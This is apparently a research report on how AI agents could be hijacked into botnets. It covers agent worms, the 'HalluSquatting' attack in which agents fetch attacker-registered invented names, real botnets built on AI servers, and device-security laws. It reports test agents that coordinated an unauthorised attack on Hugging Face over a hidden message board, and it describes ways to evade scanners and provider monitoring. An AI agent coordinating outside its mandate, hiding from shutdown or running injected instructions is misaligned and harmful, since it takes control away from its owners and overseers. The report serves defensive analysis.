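A worm spreads more slowly if it often reaches agents it can't infect. Suppose every agent runs Minimax, the attack succeeds 84% of the time, and each infected agent has two contacts. Each infected agent then infects an average of 1.68 others (R = 1.68), and the outbreak grows. If half the agents instead run a model that always resists, an average of only one of the two contacts can be infected, so R falls to 0.84 and the outbreak dies out after about six infections.

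This works only if agents with different models mix. If a company gives the same agent to all its staff and those agents mostly talk to each other, R inside the company is still 1.68.

Diversity also helps less if one attack works on many models. AgentWorm infected all five models in its tests, though at rates from 40% to 84%. It transferred less easily to Hermes, an agent program from a different developer. Hermes scans skills before installing them and blocked the attack's original skills every time. After the researchers rewrote the skills to get past the scanner, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model.

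Zha and Wang got a worm to pass through three agents running on different programs without adapting it for each one. They tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the attack worked every time on both. The result shows that differences between agent programs may not stop a worm, but both models are small and older, so it is weak evidence about stronger models.

Another kind of worm could adapt to each target. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model worked out a separate attack for each computer in an isolated network. The worm spread by attacking computers rather than by misleading agents. If attackers could use this method widely, differences between machines would give much less protection.

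Self-hosted agents have some natural diversity, because owners choose their own models. Vendor-hosted agents probably have much less.

### HalluSquatting: a broadcast through invented names

A broadcast can reach agents that never contact each other, but only if something leads them to fetch the attacker's material. An attacker could hide instructions on an obscure website, but few agents would visit it, and popular sites are hard to break into.

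*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way around this problem. Language models sometimes invent a name for something they have been asked to find. If many agents invent the same name, an attacker can register it first and wait for them to look it up. The researchers call this HalluSquatting, from "hallucination", a model's invention of false information, and "squatting", registering a name that people associate with someone else.

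This happens on GitHub, for example, because the address of every project includes the name of the account that owns it, but people usually remember only the project's name. If a user asks a coding assistant to download "librepods", a tool for using AirPods with other companies' devices, without naming the owner, the assistant may look up the owner or its model may guess.

The researchers asked six models for the download commands of 15 projects. For the ten projects from 2025, 92% of the answers named the wrong owner. For the five well-known projects from 2018 or earlier, the error rate was under 1%, probably because those addresses were in the models' training data. In 27% of the answers about the recent projects, the named account did not exist, so anyone could have registered it.

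Skills have a similar problem. ClawHub gives each skill a display name and a separate identifier, and an assistant has to work out the identifier from the name. The researchers asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 runs, it chose an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose names were likely to cause mistakes, so this 91% is not an estimate for ClawHub as a whole. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on the site, and across four models, 38 of 40 requests for it led to the same unregistered identifier.

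They then tested the whole attack, from the user's request to the agent doing what the attacker wanted. In some tests the agent ran the attacker's code, and in others it misused its own tools, for example by sending the conversation to the attacker.

| Application | Runs per test | Ran the attacker's code | Misused its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| Cursor CLI | 20 | 30% | Not reported |
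| Gemini CLI | 20 | 20% | 35% |
| Copilot Chat | 20 | 35% | Not reported |
| Cline | 20 | 45% | Not reported |
| Windsurf | 20 | 65% | Not reported |
| OpenClaw | 10 | 40–100% | 80–100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The rates ranged from 20% to 65% for the six coding tools and from 40% to 100% for the three personal assistants. OpenClaw ran the attacker's code every time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 40% of the time with GPT-5.4 Codex, because that model read the skill's files first and sometimes refused to run them.

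These samples are small. If an attack's true success rate were 74%, about one in every 20 sets of ten runs would show ten successes. Four successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. All the coding tests also used the same project, librepods. The results show that the attack works on many products, but they are too imprecise to rank the products by safety.

For safety, the researchers published only harmless copies under the invented names and added the malicious parts on their own computers, so they did not test whether ClawHub or GitHub would have caught a malicious version. ClawHub told them that its security checks block harmful releases, though Unit 42 had found malicious skills that passed those checks. NanoClaw's developers replied that the attacker's code stayed inside a container and could not reach the rest of the computer. That reduces the harm to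 the owner, but a container with internet access could still send botnet traffic.

Developers could reduce the risk fairly simply by requiring their applications to search the web before every project download. Cursor CLI found the right project 93% of the time when it searched first, but only 1% of the time when it didn't. An update could bring this rule to all of an application's users. The rule would not help when the search itself returned the wrong project, as it often did for one project with an ambiguous name.

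The companies did not agree on who should fix the problem. GitHub said the report did not describe a security risk in its service, since anyone may register an available name. OpenClaw, Cursor and OpenAI said it fell outside the scope of their security or reward programmes. Google passed it to a product team, Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub was considering reserving names that agents were likely to invent. Because such an attack combines a model's mistake, an agent's trust and a platform's open registration, each company can easily treat it as someone else's responsibility.

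### Combining a broadcast with spread

The number of agents that a broadcast captures depends on how many request the resource. Suppose 10,000 OpenClaw users request a popular skill, every request returns the attacker's copy, and 40% of the agents run its code. The attacker captures 4,000 agents and needs another 10,000 requests to capture 4,000 more.

If those 4,000 agents can also infect others, the total rises even when R is below 1. At an R of 0.63, each of them leads to an outbreak of about 2.7 agents, counting itself, for a total of roughly 10,800. An attacker could therefore almost triple the size of a successful broadcast with a worm too weak to sustain itself.

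Evidence from outside the laboratory is stronger for broadcasts than for worms. In Air Security's test, a single skill with changeable instructions gave the company control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the worm experiments described here infected a member of the public's agent.

### What limits these results in the real world

The worm experiments probably overstate how easily the same attacks would work on the strongest current models. None of the five models in AgentWorm came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But stronger models did not resist every attack; Claude Opus 4.6 ran the attacker's code 80% of the time in the HalluSquatting tests.

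Newer models resist known injections better. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 97% of attacks in several of OpenAI's tests of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools. If a worm succeeded 3% of the time, each infected agent would have to contact more than 33 others for the outbreak to grow. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks, so the models may do worse against a method GPT-Red has not found.

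Contacts would also be scarce for a worm that spread by email. Ten million Muse agents in the United States and Canada amount to about one for every 40 people. If all Muse agents read their owners' email, an infected agent that emailed 40 randomly chosen people would reach one other Muse agent on average. At a 3% success rate, each infected agent would have to email more than 1,300 people to keep the outbreak going, and spam filters and the provider would have a good chance of detecting that. But people who use agents may email each other more often than they would by chance, which would make it easier for the worm to spread.

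Real chats are also less favourable to a worm than the AgentWorm test channel. Zhang and colleagues point out that other messages would compete for the agent's attention, people might step in, and some platforms would cut or block the attacker's text. They expect real infections to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

Providers of vendor-hosted agents can watch for the same text appearing in thousands of agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated search for attacks on the company's browser agent, meant to let it defend against them before criminals use them. Nobody can monitor all self-hosted agents in the same way. A company that supplies models to many OpenClaw users might notice a worm's text in their requests, but it wouldn't see requests from owners who run their models at home.

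Both studies used OpenClaw releases from March 2026. The project has since changed some of its settings, but the sandbox is still optional.

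## Have agents been used in botnets yet, and how much harm could one do?

Attackers have built botnets from servers that run AI software, and the operators of one botnet install an AI agent on the machines they capture. But no public report establishes that anyone has built a large botnet from consumers' own agents. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, claims this has happened with OpenClaw, but its evidence is weak.

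### Attacks on the computer that runs the AI

According to DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet*, attackers hijacked OpenClaw servers and used them mainly for web scraping (copying data such as prices from websites in bulk). The company also saw attempts to take over customers' accounts and commit payment fraud. Travel and retail sites were the main targets.

DataDome's researchers used internet scans to find copies of OpenClaw, then compared them with the traffic reaching their customers' websites. A match shows that a server with OpenClaw on it sent suspicious requests, but not who ordered them. The server may not have been hijacked, since someone who wants to copy airline prices can rent a cheap server, install OpenClaw and scrape with it. DataDome points out that this makes OpenClaw attractive to attackers who need disposable servers.

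DataDome does not describe better evidence, such as an owner who confirmed a break-in, malware from an affected server, or a command-and-control server that many of the copies contacted. It also does not say how many servers attackers hijacked. No independent source appears to have confirmed the botnet. The traffic was also crude. Only 10% of sessions included an attempt at the JavaScript tests that websites use to tell browsers from bots. If attackers did hijack these agents, they seem to have used them as ordinary servers and made little use of the AI.

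The malicious skills that posed as automatic updaters are stronger evidence, because any computer that ran one became a bot in the full sense. The number of victims is unknown.

A botnet called PoeLLM is much better documented. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs watched its traffic and found that it had hit more than 3,400 servers since April 2026 (Markovic, *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, 2026). The attacker scanned mostly for LiteLLM, which passes requests to different language models, and Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF. When a vulnerable copy answered, the attacker sent it a request that made the server download the malware. The server then mined cryptocurrency and helped look for new victims.

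The malware found its command-and-control server by reading a poem in a file on GitHub, picking out four words and converting each into a number. In one version, "driver", "diode", "decryption" and "string" gave the internet address 92.119.165.74. The attacker could direct every bot to a new server by changing the four words.

Most of the victims ran LiteLLM or Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. These programs supply models to agents but are not agents, and hundreds of other victims ran software that had nothing to do with AI. The attacker probably chose the victims because they were exposed and had known flaws. Still, an OpenClaw owner who runs a model at home may use Ollama, and keeping OpenClaw up to date would not protect Ollama. PoeLLM is also small, with less than 1% of the 600,000 devices Mirai had at its peak.

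### Attacks that borrow someone else's model

An attacker can misuse an agent without putting malware on its owner's computer. Air Security did this to more than 26,000 agents in its June research test, but no criminal case on that scale appears to be public.

The closest case so far to an agent botnet is an attack agent that researchers at the security company Symantec described in October 2026. Poireault (2026) explains in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the agent searches the internet for exposed language models and sends its own work to them, so their owners pay for it. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools, some of them for stealing passwords and managing botnets.

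Symantec obtained the instructions with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these came from all kinds of visitors, so they don't indicate the size of a botnet. The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec has good evidence of what the agent was designed to do but did not see it succeed. The agent's design required only access to the model, whereas a hijacked personal agent would also have given the attacker the owner's mailbox and accounts.

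### Botnets that attackers build with AI

ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet in which an AI agent runs on the captured machines. Its operators break into servers where the container program Docker accepts commands from the internet without a login. They then install Hermes, a free agent program that AgentWorm also tested, and replace only the file that sets its personality. The new file's 39 lines tell the agent to carry out tasks it receives through Telegram, stay on the machine and collect credentials.

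The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) explains how the botnet carries out an order. An operator sends a task in Telegram, and Hermes forwards it to a language model. The model writes commands, and Hermes runs them on the server and sends back the results. Carbonato's operators can ask for almost anything in ordinary language, whereas Mirai's could choose only from the functions programmed into it.

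ThreatDown found the operators' files in storage left open to the public. The files are strong evidence of how the botnet works but weaker evidence of how many servers it contains. They show that the operators used their own agents and did not need to capture anyone else's.

Other attackers run the agent themselves. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* that a Russian hacker had misled Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, by claiming to be an authorised penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems. A month later, Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* described an AI-assisted program for controlling a botnet.

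AI agents have broken into organisations in attacks that involved no botnet and did not require hijacking a consumer's agent. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent looking for its Amazon cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

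| Case | What attackers captured | Main evidence | Did they capture personal agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw scraping | Allegedly, OpenClaw servers | A vendor's traffic analysis | Unproven |
| PoeLLM | More than 3,400 servers, most running AI services | Traffic to the attacker's server | Not shown |
| Symantec's attack agent | Intended to use other people's models | Instructions sent to a decoy | Not shown |
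| Carbonato | Servers with exposed Docker | The operators' own files | No, they installed their own |
| Gemini CLI botnet | Machines for a small botnet | Press report | Not shown |

### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and thought it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period runs from March to September 2027, so events have not yet tested the warning. He was writing about what a swarm might be able to do, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will.

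He wrote that AI is improving much faster than before, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He also wrote that agents had already coordinated attacks nobody had asked for, and that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage if they were as badly aligned with their developers' intentions.

His main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a hacking test in July but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days.

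The incident supports Amodei's point about coordination, but a persistent botnet would also have to keep running after the developer tried to stop it. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agents' safety classifiers, which are meant to block harmful activity, were off for the test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026).

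Greg Notch of the security company Expel told Sabin that a malicious swarm was "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between concept and reality. The criticism is fair, because Amodei gave few details of how a swarm would get from attacking one company to controlling millions of machines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", but his reply, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026), does not mention the botnet.

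Amodei was writing about AI that acts against its developers' wishes, whereas a criminal who hijacks personal agents makes them act against their owners' wishes. Safer defaults on personal agents would leave a swarm fewer machines to capture, but would not stop it.

### Is the internet too varied to take over?

Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to picture. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

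Dhamani is probably right that this is close to impossible if it means controlling nearly every connected machine. An attacker would have to exploit a great many separate flaws faster than owners could fix them. AI makes this easier, since an attacker could assign different agents to different systems, and a laboratory worm has already generated a separate attack for each computer it encountered.

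So far, though, agents have mostly used familiar methods. Sabin (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during tests. The agents relied on methods such as using stolen logins and exposed keys, and many only reached databases and websites that were already public. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, who helped investigate some of the incidents, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". Replacing leaked keys and fixing known flaws would stop many attacks of this kind.

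But an attacker can do serious damage without controlling the whole internet. Dyn counted at most 100,000 devices in the 2016 attack that made Amazon and Netflix hard to reach. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. The internet's variety therefore limits the number of machines an attacker can control much more than it limits the harm.

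### Who pays for the computing?

An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has infected its devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI swarm would also need models and computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the most capable models need huge data centres, so a runaway copy could run in only a few places.

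If every bot in a botnet of 100,000 used a model all day, at an assumed $2 each, the model time would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year.

With hijacked agents, the attacker would not have to pay any of this. If all 100,000 used their owners' model accounts, each owner would pay about $60 more a month. Owners on a fixed-price subscription might not see a higher bill, because the provider would bear the cost up to the plan's usage limit. Criminals have already thought of this. Symantec's researchers wrote that by using a stranger's model or a stolen key, the attack agent's operators "shift that cost onto the victim", Poireault reports. Carbonato's instructions also prioritize stealing keys to AI services.

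Not every bot needs a model, either. In the attack that Symantec described, the model plans the attack, and ordinary programs do the scanning, break-ins and mining. One model could direct thousands of simple bots this way for a few dollars a day.

Computing costs are thus a real obstacle to a swarm that has to pay for its own computing, but a weak one to a botnet of hijacked agents, because their owners pay the bills. An owner who normally spends $10 a month on a model would still have a good chance of noticing a charge of $70, and a spending limit would stop the agent much sooner.

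Thickstun's point about data centres applies only to running a copy of a model. A captured laptop can't run the strongest models, but it can send requests to them, as OpenClaw already does. The shortage of suitable hardware matters only once a provider refuses those requests.

### Can providers cut attackers off?

A company that sells access to a model can monitor how customers use it and close abusers' accounts. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". This control is a serious problem for an attacker who uses a single paid account.

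This is less of a problem for an attacker who uses thousands of hijacked accounts, because each belongs to a real customer and may show a normal amount of activity. The provider could look for the same suspicious instructions across many accounts, but closing those accounts would also cut off their owners. Blocking only the malicious requests would avoid this, if the provider could recognise them reliably.

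Developers lose control of open-weight models because anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has said attackers switched to such models in several cases after running into Claude's safeguards. Lee accepts that providers can't control open models but points out that attackers must then pay for the computers to run them. The LLMjacking case shows that attackers may be able to pass on that cost too, by using open models that other people have left exposed.

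Whoever owns the hardware can still switch it off. If an attacker rents a powerful server to run an open model, the hosting company can end the contract once someone reports the abuse. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, told Ortutay that an AI system might avoid being shut down by running on computers whose owners don't know it is there. But it would have to stay hidden while doing a lot of computing, and replace each machine it lost. With open models, stopping an attack depends on many hosts that each see a small part of it, rather than on one company that can monitor the whole operation.

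### What could a botnet of agents do?

| Harm | Mirai's devices | Hijacked personal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic floods | Main use | Possible, but hosts could stop them quickly |
| Fraud in the owner's name | Little opportunity | Purchases and messages through signed-in accounts |
| Theft of data | Little of value on most devices | Mail, files and saved conversations |
| Further intrusion | Guessing passwords on other devices | Deceiving the owner's contacts, reaching work accounts |
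| Hiding other attacks | Household addresses | Household addresses only if the agent runs at home |

Self-hosted agents could produce a large traffic flood. If all 30,000 OpenClaw copies that Cruz counted were online at once and each could send 100 megabits per second, they could send 3 terabits per second in total, about three times the peak of the 2016 attacks on OVH. But most exposed copies run on rented servers, which the hosting companies can disconnect. A flood from Muse or Dots would come from the provider's own network, so the provider could stop it at the source.

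Fraud makes better use of an agent's access to accounts. A hijacked agent's purchase may look normal to a shop because it comes from the owner's usual agent and account. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 agents each buy a $50 gift card, and a quarter of the purchases go through. The attacker gets $125,000 in gift cards, but 2,500 people have an unexplained charge on their accounts, and some will complain within days.

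Data theft is harder to notice and reverse than an attack that floods websites with traffic. Websites knocked offline by 100,000 hijacked cameras would come back when the flood stopped, but an attacker who controlled 100,000 agents that can read their owners' mail could copy 100,000 mailboxes and keep the copies after the botnet was shut down.

The stolen mail would also help with further break-ins. An attacker who has read a conversation between two colleagues can reply in the same thread, from the right address and in a familiar style. Attackers can also spread from one account to its owner's contacts without deceiving anyone. Sabin reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts, read private messages and spread to the victims' contacts without a click. The worm attacked the messaging app, not an AI agent, but an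 agent connected to such an app could offer another way in.

Ordinary home devices are still better than agents for hiding the origin of other attacks. A website may accept traffic from a household connection but block it from a data centre, where most exposed OpenClaw copies and all vendor-hosted agents run. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet that turns devices such as routers into relays for other people's traffic.

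A botnet of agents could therefore be far smaller than Mirai and still do more harm to the people whose agents it hijacked. Hijacking ten thousand agents with access to mail and payments would be a serious breach, even though a botnet of ten thousand cameras would have been minor in 2016.

### When one breach reaches every agent

An attacker who compromised the system that Meta uses to update or control Muse could take over all 10 million agents at once, about 17 times as many bots as Mirai had at its peak. Differences between owners' settings would give little protection if the attacker could change those settings centrally.

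The damage would depend on how quickly the provider reacted. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update. If Meta took as long to stop a malicious instruction, and one in ten agents could send email and each of those sent one message a minute, they would send 78 million messages in that time. An attacker could also copy a great deal of data.

The provider could then shut down every agent, so an attack on this scale would probably end within hours unless the intruder had also locked out the provider's staff.

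An attacker who wanted to keep control for longer would use only a small fraction of the agents. One in a thousand Muse agents is still 10,000, and the attacker could choose those whose owners work at banks or run other companies' computer systems. If each agent received a differently worded order, a search for identical text across accounts would find nothing.

No such breach of a personal-agent provider is publicly known. The reported flaws in Muse exposed individual users' virtual machines or chats, and getting from one user's agent to the system that controls all of them would be much harder. But the Hugging Face incident suggests that harm could start without an outside attacker. The agents in that incident were test agents with no access to consumers' accounts. If a provider's consumer agents began to coordinate in the same way, they would already have access to their users' mail and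 money.

For self-hosted agents, the more likely danger is many separate break-ins that nobody can clean up centrally, while for vendor-hosted agents it is a rare failure that affects nearly everyone. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing control of 10 million vendor-hosted agents averages 10,000 agents a year, the same as a botnet that captures 10,000 self-hosted agents every year. The vendor failure would still be harder to deal with, because banks and mail providers can help 10,000 victims over a year, but 10 million in one afternoon would overwhelm them.

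## What do IoT baseline-security laws require, and do they cover agents?

Most of these laws regulate physical devices, so they cover an agent only if a manufacturer builds it into one. The main exception is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which also covers software that people install. But most of the Act does not apply until December 2027, and it has special rules for free software and for services that run on a provider's servers.

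### The standard behind the laws

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 303 645 in June 2020 as a voluntary security standard for consumer IoT devices. It has 13 groups of security provisions.

| Group | Main demand | Binding in the UK? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passwords | No default password shared by every unit | Yes |
| 2. Reports of flaws | A public way for outsiders to report them | Yes |
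| 3. Updates | Secure updates and a published support period | Only the published period |
| 4. Stored secrets | Safe storage of keys and passwords | No |
| 5. Communication | Suitable encryption | No |
| 6. Attack surface | Unused ports and services switched off | No |
| 7. Software integrity | A check that nobody has altered the software | No |
| 8. Personal data | Protection when the device sends it | No |
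| 9. Outages | Recovery after a loss of power or network | No |
| 10. Usage data | Checks for signs of attack, if the maker collects such data | No |
| 11. Deletion | An easy way for users to erase their data | No |
| 12. Set-up | Simple, secure installation | No |
| 13. Input | Checks on the data the device receives | No |

The UK's law took effect on 29 April 2024. According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, it bans universal default passwords and easily guessable ones. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report security problems and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates.

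The password rule would make Mirai's list of 62 logins nearly useless against a new device that complied. Australia based its rules on the UK's, and the government's *Explanatory Statement, Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025* (2025) explains that manufacturers cannot comply by numbering their passwords ("password1", "password2") or by using the serial number, unless they scramble the serial number with an accepted cryptographic method. The rule covers passwords in the hardware and in preinstalled software, so it appears to cover the hidden second passwords that some of Mirai's targets had.

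Neither country made the sixth group binding, so a manufacturer can still ship a camera with Telnet open to the internet, as long as its password is unique.

### Six laws compared

| Law | In force | Products | Main duties | Proof of compliance | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB-327 | 1 January 2020 | Physical devices that can connect to the internet | "Reasonable" security; a unique password or one set at first use is enough for remote logins | None required | No fine specified; only public prosecutors can sue |
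| Japan's technical rules | April 2020 | Devices that connect directly to a telecoms network | Access control, a unique password or a prompt to change it, ability to update | Certificate or manufacturer's own confirmation | Operators may refuse to connect the device |
| UK PSTI regime | 29 April 2024 | Consumer connectable products, with exceptions | The three duties above | Manufacturer's statement | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
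| EU radio-equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected radio equipment | Protect networks, personal data and payments | Manufacturer's own assessment if it fully applies approved standards; otherwise an outside body | Set by each member state |
| Australia's rules | 4 March 2026 | Consumer smart devices, with exceptions | Much the same three duties as in the UK | Manufacturer's statement | Compliance, stop and recall notices |
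| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Connected hardware and software | Secure design and defaults, updates, reporting | Usually the manufacturer's own assessment | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher amount is the limit. PSTI stands for the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act.

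The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from the timetable on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The technical standards that will explain how to comply are running late. In July, the Commission proposed giving drafters two more months for the standards due in 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The proposal would not change the dates in the Act. The radio-equipment rules end on the day the Act fully applies, according to a notice from CAICT, a Chinese telecoms research institute.

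The two EU laws come closest to addressing the harm that botnets do to outsiders. The radio-equipment rules require that a device not harm the network or misuse its resources. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires products to minimise their negative effect on "services provided by other devices or networks". A camera that joins a DDoS attack does this kind of harm, though neither phrase mentions botnets. The UK's three duties protect outsiders only indirectly, by making devices harder to take over.

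### Stating a support period and supplying updates

The UK requires manufacturers to say how long they will provide updates, but it sets no minimum period. If a camera goes on sale in January 2028 with a stated support period of one year, and someone finds a serious flaw in June 2030, the manufacturer has met this duty even if it never fixes the flaw. Publishing the period helps buyers choose, but it does not protect the websites that the camera might later attack.

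Australia goes slightly further. According to its explanatory statement, manufacturers must supply "available" security updates during the stated period, as far as practicable, and may not shorten a period they have published. This seems to require them to deliver fixes that already exist, but not to write new ones. They also still choose the length of the period.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer of the same camera would have to fix the flaw. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. During that time the manufacturer must deal with flaws without delay and supply free security updates. Each update must stay available for at least ten years.

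The Act also requires automatic security updates to be on by default where suitable for the product, with an easy way to switch them off. OpenClaw's automatic updater was off by default in September 2026, so it would probably not comply if this requirement applied to it.

### What the laws leave out

None of these laws requires manufacturers to bring every device already in people's homes up to the new standard. The Australian Government puts the average life of a smart device at about five years. If every device lasted exactly that long and sales were steady, about half of the devices in British homes in December 2026 would have been sold since the UK law took effect. The equivalent share in Australia would be 15%. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements would not cover every device in use until the end of 2032.

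Jones Day (2026), a law firm, points out that the Act's reporting duties also cover products sold before December 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in an old camera must warn the authorities within 24 hours and tell the affected users. It does not have to fix the flaw unless another law or a contract requires it.

The cut-off works differently for software, because a developer can keep supplying the same version for years. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, explains that a version reaches the market once, when the developer first supplies it commercially. Later downloads don't count as new products. An update counts as a new product only if it is a "substantial modification", such as one that changes the product's purpose or significantly changes its security risks.

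An agent released in 2026 could therefore stay partly outside the Act for some time. A small bug fix in 2028 would probably not bring it under the Act, but an update that let it make payments probably would. Even then, according to Orrick, the developer of a product from before the cut-off would not have to make the whole product comply.

The law may apply to direct imports without anyone being able to enforce it. Australia's rules cover any manufacturer that could reasonably expect its product to reach Australian consumers, and the UK's cover manufacturers that sell to British ones. But if an obscure company posts a $20 camera from abroad straight to a buyer, the regulator may find no local importer or shop to penalise. It would have to stop the parcels or persuade the online marketplace to remove the listing.

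National laws also do little about devices in other countries. None of the six laws applies in Colombia, which had 14% of Mirai's infections, and devices there can flood a British website with traffic as easily as devices in Britain can. Countries without such laws may still benefit if manufacturers sell the same model everywhere. Australia encouraged this by keeping its rules close to the UK's and accepting the same statement of compliance if it contains all the required information.

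Most of the laws also let manufacturers vouch for their own products. In Australia, the manufacturer declares that the product complies "in the opinion of the manufacturer". The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar default but makes exceptions for products that it considers riskier:

- Ordinary products need only the manufacturer's own assessment.
- Routers, security cameras, browsers, password managers and smart-home assistants need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer fully applies approved standards or holds a suitable EU certificate.
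- Firewalls and container software need an outside assessment or a suitable EU certificate.

Routers and security cameras, which made up most of the devices Mirai infected, are therefore in the middle group. Once the standards exist, manufacturers of these products can avoid outside testing by following them. The Act partly compensates with coordinated checks by national authorities, whose inspectors may buy products under a false identity. These checks can catch a dishonest manufacturer, but usually only after its products are on sale.

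### A self-hosted open-source agent

None of the five device laws would cover OpenClaw if a user downloaded it and installed it on a laptop. California's law covers physical objects, and it exempts a device's manufacturer from any duty concerning unrelated software that the user adds. It also exempts app stores from having to check whether the software they offer complies, so it would not require a registry like ClawHub to screen its skills.

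Japan exempts computers and smartphones on which users can freely install software. The UK exempts desktops, laptops and tablets that can't connect to a mobile network, unless they are designed exclusively for children under 14. Australia exempts computers, smartphones and all tablets. Its government cites the manufacturers' complex supply chains as the reason. The EU's radio-equipment rules can apply to a laptop, but not to a program that its owner later installs.

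The Cyber Resilience Act covers any "product with digital elements" that can connect to a device or network. It defines that term as "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". OpenClaw qualifies because it is software that people install and that connects to the internet. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent sold as a command-line program as an example of a covered product.

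But the Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Charging for the program would clearly count. According to Orrick's summary, a free open-source program can also count if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, or requires users to provide personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. Optional support sold separately does not make the program commercial.

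OpenClaw is free, and its users normally pay other companies for the language model. If the people who publish it earn nothing from it, the Act does not treat anyone as its manufacturer. The rest depends on who is responsible for the project:

| Who supplies the agent | Likely status under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A person who publishes it for free | Outside the Act | None |
| A foundation or company that supports a free version intended for commercial use | Open-source steward | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting |
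| A company that sells its own version | Manufacturer | All of them, including secure defaults and updates |

A steward must have a written policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of flaws. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. But it does not have to turn on a sandbox or automatic updates, and authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act.

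This light treatment is reasonable because volunteers who give away useful code might stop if they faced the duties of a large company, and many commercial products rely on such code. But a free agent exposes its owner's mailbox just as much as a paid one. Popularity doesn't change a project's status either, so one with a million users can remain outside the Act while a small company that sells 500 copies of a rival agent has to comply.

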